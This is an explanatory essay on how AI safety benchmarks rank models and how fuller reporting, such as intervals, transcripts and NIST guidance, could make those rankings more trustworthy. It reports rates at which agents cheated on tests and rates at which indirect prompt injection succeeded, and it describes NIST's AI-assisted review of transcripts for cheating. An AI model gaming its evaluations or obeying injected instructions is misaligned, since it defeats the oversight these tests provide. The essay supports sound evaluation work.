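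Gray Swan's results show why a company's name is a poor substitute for a particular model's score. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs, while its Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8%, a bigger difference than the one between Neon and Grok 4.7. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1% of runs, while the earlier Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1%, more often than some of Google's Gemini 4 models.

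The top-ranked models also change with the hazard being tested. OpenAI and Anthropic models took the first seven places on the cheating test, but two Google models did best on another Gray Swan benchmark, which measures indirect prompt injection. In this kind of attack, an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch report, puts the chance that at least one of 15 attacks succeeds at 2.3% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 2.5% for its Gemini 4 Carbon, with Anthropic's Claude models close behind.

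Faisal describes this as the leaderboard flipping, which is true of Google's position but not of the whole order. Open-weight models did badly on both tests. At least one of the 15 attacks succeeded against Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro 64.7% of the time and against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% of the time. Open-weight models from both companies were also among the worst for cheating. A buyer whose agent will read emails from strangers has good reason to check the injection results first, where the newest Gemini models do at least as well as the models that cheat least.

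## Which reporting standards would help and what they cannot fix

Several doubts about the current safety rankings would disappear if the publishers released more of their results. Medical imaging researchers faced the same problem with their competitions, and in 2018 their main conference began to require fuller reporting.

### What a compulsory form changed

Maier-Hein and colleagues' list of 53 details covers a competition's organisation, data, annotators, scoring and results. Organisers reported 62% of these details for the median task. They named the metric for nearly every task but explained the ranking method for only 36%. For two thirds of tasks, they didn't describe how annotators had marked the correct answers.

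For its 2018 meeting, the MICCAI conference turned 40 of the 53 items into a form and required anyone proposing a competition to fill in at least 90% of it. The median completion rate for the 16 proposals was 100%, and none was below 98%. In their preprint, Maier-Hein and colleagues compare this with a median of 53% for the same items in earlier tasks.

The form clearly got organisers to write more down, but the comparison overstates its effect. A system that requires 90% can hardly produce a median below 90%. Also, the 2018 figure comes from plans, while the earlier one comes from papers and websites. Organisers may not carry out their plans, and Maier-Hein and colleagues noted that the conference could not check. They called the form only a first step.

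Better reporting also doesn't guarantee more stable rankings, since a perfectly described test may still have only 20 scans. Maier-Hein and colleagues ran their bootstrap tests on competitions from 2015, so they have no comparable figure for competitions that used the form. The Medical Segmentation Decathlon, held in 2018, had very stable rankings. But Antonelli and colleagues report median Dice scores from 0.08 to 0.71 on its secret tasks, and teams that far apart would probably have kept their order without the form. A later competition on early cancer in the gullet had a much less secure winner. Neither case shows whether the form helped. A convincing study would run the same bootstrap on similar competitions from before and after 2018.

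The list became a formal guideline a year later. *BIAS* (Maier-Hein, Martel and colleagues, 2019) gives a checklist of 42 main items and 79 sub-items for papers about competitions. Organisers note the page where each item appears, and peer reviewers can ask for anything missing. The checklist is modelled on CONSORT, which journals such as *The Lancet* require for papers on randomised medical trials, but BIAS is voluntary.

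Some of its items cover problems that error bars would not reveal. For example, organisers should state who had access to the test answers and when. The researchers knew of a competition in which the people who annotated the test data had also annotated extra training data for only some teams.

### Voluntary guidance for AI tests

The closest AI counterpart is NIST's draft guidance on benchmark testing, which opened for comment in January 2026. It is voluntary and mainly for the technical staff who run tests. According to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), NIST recommends that evaluators quantify uncertainty, qualify their claims, and consider publishing results for individual items as well as totals. NIST describes releasing transcripts, the full records of what a model did, as an emerging practice.

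The Princeton researchers want NIST to make repeated runs a basic requirement. A single run doesn't show whether an agent fails on the same tasks every time. Two agents could each complete 70% of their tasks, with one always failing on the same 30% and the other failing on different tasks each time. The first agent's owner can keep it away from the tasks it fails, but the second agent's owner can't rely on it for any of them.

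In its February 2026 statistical guidance, NIST asks evaluators to state which questions a score is meant to cover. It also demonstrates a method that estimates each model's ability and each question's difficulty. With data from 22 models, this method often gave narrower intervals than simple averages, though it needs more assumptions. It can also separate the two kinds of failure in the Princeton example. A group of models averaged about 83% on both a table-reading task and a logic task, but their results on any one question were more consistent in the table-reading task.

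Shared transcripts have already exposed a difference in evaluators' test settings. NIST's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* reports that its staff had been running SWE-bench Verified with internet access while other evaluators ran it without. The benchmark's documentation gave no clear preferred setting, and staff discovered the difference by reading the other evaluators' published transcripts. Public transcripts also let outsiders check how much a loophole in the same benchmark had affected its leaderboard.

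Reading every transcript by hand would take too long. NIST's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* describes a system in which several AI models review each transcript and rate their confidence, from 1 to 10, that the agent cheated. NIST counts a case of cheating when the average rating is at least 5. The AI reviewers also make mistakes, so staff checked their findings by hand while refining the instructions.

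The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science wants evaluators to check automated scoring against human judgements on a representative sample and to work out whether a benchmark has enough items. But its guide does not cover refusal tests, attacks on safeguards, agent tests, or tests of how a model tends to behave, which make up most of what the public safety rankings measure. It also does not cover how to interpret results.

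Two voluntary standards come from researchers. STREAM (2025) sets out what AI companies should disclose in model reports about tests of dangerous capabilities, starting with chemistry and biology. BetterBench (2024) is a way of grading benchmarks on their design, documentation and upkeep. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) lists both among earlier efforts that each cover only part of the evaluation process.

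Reuel and colleagues also examined about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. They found that 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric lacked at least one basic setting needed to rerun the test, such as the limit on answer length. Both the developer and an outside group had published results for 180 pairs of model and benchmark. For these pairs, the outside groups reported 16.6% of the settings on average, and the developers reported none. The audit relies on records collected largely by software, so some of the missing settings may appear elsewhere, such as in a paper's appendix, but a reader comparing scores on a leaderboard usually won't have them.

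The closest thing to a requirement is the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which applies to companies that sign it. According to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, the code requires model evaluations to demonstrate reproducibility and validity, both within the test and outside it.

### When to say "state of the art"

In his May 2026 position paper, Oh tests claims that a model is state of the art with three measures:

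effect size = average lead across tasks / standard deviation of the leads

win rate = share of tasks on which the leading model does better

breakdown point = smallest share of tasks whose removal ends the lead

He calls a comparison fragile if the effect size is 0.2 or less, the win rate is 60% or less, or the breakdown point is 20% or less. Suppose one model beats another by 9 points on one task and loses by half a point on each of nine others. It leads by 0.45 points on average, but the comparison is fragile by all three measures because the effect size is about 0.15, the win rate is 10%, and removing one of the ten tasks reverses the order.

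Among the top models on ten leaderboards, the share of fragile comparisons ranged from 39% on HELM's version of MMLU to 75% on a forecasting benchmark. The forecasting share dropped to 62% when Oh used absolute errors instead of squared errors for the same models and data. Squaring lets one very bad result dominate the average.

These checks are limited as tests of evidence because they ignore the number of items in each task. They count a model as fragile if it has a large, well-measured lead on one task and small losses elsewhere, though that model might suit a buyer who cares mainly about that task. When a lead is narrow or inconsistent, Oh suggests wording such as "ranks first on this benchmark", along with the win rate and effect size, but he doesn't propose a pass mark. He responds to the objection that users only want the best average by arguing that an average can help them find a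 good model but doesn't justify claiming that the model is better in general.

Researchers could do all this without new experiments, but few do. Oh argues that this is because anyone who makes modest claims loses out to rivals who make bold ones, so conferences and leaderboards have to change the rules for everyone. MICCAI's experience supports this, at least on reporting, because organisers filled in the form once the conference required it.

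### A remedy for each weakness

No single standard covers every weakness of AI rankings, but each weakness has a matching remedy.

| Weakness | What to publish | What stays uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Too few test items | The gap between each pair of models with a paired interval, and rank intervals | The order of models too close to separate |
| A judge that makes more mistakes on one model | Results from several judges, and each judge's errors on each model, checked against human labels | Answers on which people disagree |
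| A setup that favours one model | Results under several setups, with all settings | How the models would do in a buyer's own product |
| A combining rule that picks the winner | Every category score, and the order under several rules | Which rule suits the reader's purpose |
| Missing or unusable results | The number for each model, the causes, and the rule for counting them | What the missing answers would have been |
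| Rates that measure different things | The definition of success, the number of tries, and what the attacker can do | Whether the definition captures what readers mean by safety |
| Mistakes that nobody looked for | The result for each item, and transcripts where possible | Mistakes in material that has to stay secret |

Evaluators should choose the judges, setups and rules before they see any results. Otherwise they could keep adding setups until one produced the winner they wanted. They could also make a sound ranking look fragile by including a setup that suits none of the models.

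They should also name the method behind their rank intervals. Chandra and Xie review several methods and explain that those that test every pair can be too cautious and become slow with many competitors. The 173 entries on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard, for example, form 14,878 pairs.

Results for individual items are especially useful because readers can use them to do many of the other calculations, including paired intervals, which they can't calculate from total scores.

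### A report on three chatbots

Suppose a company wants a chatbot for its public website, and an evaluator tests three candidates called Alder, Birch and Cedar. All the figures below are invented. The percentages are harmful-response rates, so lower is better.

| | Alder | Birch | Cedar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main result, one try per request | 3.0% | 3.5% | 9.0% |
| Unusable answers counted as harmful | 3.2% | 4.3% | 9.3% |
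| Second judge | 4.1% | 3.8% | 10.2% |
| Second system prompt | 3.4% | 3.1% | 8.7% |
| At least one harmful answer in ten tries | 11% | 9% | 24% |
| Worst of four categories | 6% | 5% | 19% |
| Rank interval, main result | 1–2 | 1–2 | 3 |
| Tier | First | First | Second |

The text of the report could read as follows.

> Alder and Birch gave fewer harmful answers than Cedar, but the test does not show whether Alder or Birch is safer. It measures how often a chatbot gives usable harmful help to a member of the public who asks in a single English message, without trying to get around its safeguards. It has 1,200 requests, 300 in each of four categories. The evaluator chose the requests, judges, settings and rules before the first run, and ran no other safety tests on these chatbots. In the main result, Birch's rate is 0.5 percentage points above Alder's (interval −1.0 to 2.0). Cedar's is 5.5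 points above Birch's (3.4 to 7.6) and 6.0 points above Alder's (4.0 to 8.0). The intervals are paired and corrected for three comparisons, with 95% confidence overall. Cedar had the highest rate in all four categories. Two AI judges labelled every answer in the main run. Experts then labelled all the answers that either judge had flagged, plus 200 randomly chosen others from each chatbot. Among the flagged answers, they confirmed 33 harmful ones from Alder, 36 from Birch and 101 from Cedar. Among the others, they found one harmful answer, from Birch. The evaluator reran requests after connection failures. The providers' filters blocked two answers from Alder, nine from Birch and three from Cedar. The evaluator counted these as safe in the main result, because the user received no harmful help. The evaluator has published all settings and the result for each request under a code number, and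 approved researchers can read the requests and answers. The test does not cover long conversations, other languages or chatbots that use tools.

Alder's developer could advertise first place using either of the first two rows, and Birch's developer could do so using any of the next four. The full report shows that first place depends on the row chosen, so neither claim is justified. Cedar comes last in every row, and no weighting of the categories could move it up because it has the highest rate in each one.

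The expert labels also support placing Cedar in the lower tier. Experts found one harmful answer among the 200 that neither judge flagged, but the confidence interval for that rate extends to 2.8%, so the judges may have missed many more of Birch's harmful answers. Even at that limit, Birch's rate on these requests would be about 5.6%, compared with at least 8.4% for Cedar. The company can rule out Cedar on this evidence and choose between the other two on price or on a test closer to its own use.

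### What fuller reporting costs

The main run needs 3,600 answers from the three chatbots, and the second system prompt needs another 3,600. Sending every request ten times adds 32,400, about four fifths of the total. An evaluator with less money could repeat only 300 of the requests, which would cut the total from 39,600 answers to 15,300. The experts would have to label roughly 850 answers, which would take about 28 hours at two minutes each.

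Tests that include automated attacks cost far more. Beyer and colleagues estimate that one common attack takes about 256,000 passes through the model for each request, so a university may not be able to afford to run it under several setups. They suggest that each benchmark include a small fixed subset for development and that researchers reserve the full set for headline claims. They also warn that researchers may come to accept results on the subset as sufficient. If every team chooses its own small subset instead, the field doesn't save money, because later researchers must rerun older methods on the new subset to compare them fairly.

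The cost of running evaluations is a weaker excuse for leaving out the rest, because evaluators can get paired intervals, category scores, the number of tries and the count of unusable answers from runs they have already done.

### Leaked items and dangerous answers

Publishing every request would let outsiders check a benchmark thoroughly, but it would also let developers train on it. One response is to test models on data developers have never seen. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* describes a programme that does this, starting with models that handle both images and text.

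Evaluators can keep requests private and still publish the result for each one under a code number, as in the report on Alder, Birch and Cedar. Outsiders could then recalculate every gap and interval, and repeat the calculations with one category left out at a time. But they couldn't check whether a request was harmful or whether the judge had labelled the answer correctly. NIST suggests releasing a representative subset of transcripts, which would allow some of those checks while keeping the remaining items unseen.

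Beyer and colleagues propose releasing new test sets regularly, perhaps every quarter. This limits the damage from leaks but makes it harder to compare models over time, since a model tested in March and one tested in June would get different requests. The evaluator would need to rerun the older model on the new set, which may be impossible if its developer has withdrawn it.

Answers about weapons can be too dangerous to publish even after a benchmark is retired. When evaluators can't share transcripts, NIST recommends that they share the settings and the method of review instead. Readers can then judge whether the procedure was sensible but not whether the labels were right. A few trusted outsiders with access to the answers could check the labels, but everyone else would have to trust their findings.

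### Choosing which test to cite

A laboratory can report one test in full and never mention the others it ran. Suppose its model is exactly as safe as a rival's, and it compares the two on eight independent tests. Its model has an over 99% chance of scoring higher on at least one test, and about an 18% chance of showing a significant lead at the 5% level on at least one. The laboratory could then publish that test with correct confidence intervals and complete settings, and readers could not tell that it had run the other seven.

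Publishing test plans in advance would help, as long as laboratories also published the results of every test in the plan. The audit by Reuel and colleagues has a field for a link to such a plan, and it was empty for all 635 benchmarks. Independent testing also helps, and it is already more common for safety than for some other subjects. Developers were the only source of results for 0.8% of safety benchmarks, compared with 15.1% of agent benchmarks. But a company can still choose which independent score to advertise.

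### Complete reports of the wrong test

Supporters of the validity view can accept all these remedies and still object that a fully documented test may measure the wrong thing. Reuel and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their completeness score, which measures whether documentation exists, not whether the test is rigorous. If the company's customers mostly hold long conversations with its chatbot, the report on Alder, Birch and Cedar may be a poor guide to which one the company should buy, even though nothing in it is wrong.

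Standards could make this problem worse. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that automated scoring can draw evaluators towards qualities that a machine can score easily. Reporting requirements could strengthen that tendency, because evaluators can easily and completely document refusals of single messages, but it is much harder to document whether months of a chatbot's advice left someone worse off.

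Reporting can reveal a mismatch between the patients in a test and the patients for whom a method is intended. Maier-Hein and colleagues ask organisers to describe the two groups separately. In the MARIO eye-scan competition, this would have shown readers that the main test set covered a single French city, but only the scans from Algeria could show how the ranking would change elsewhere.
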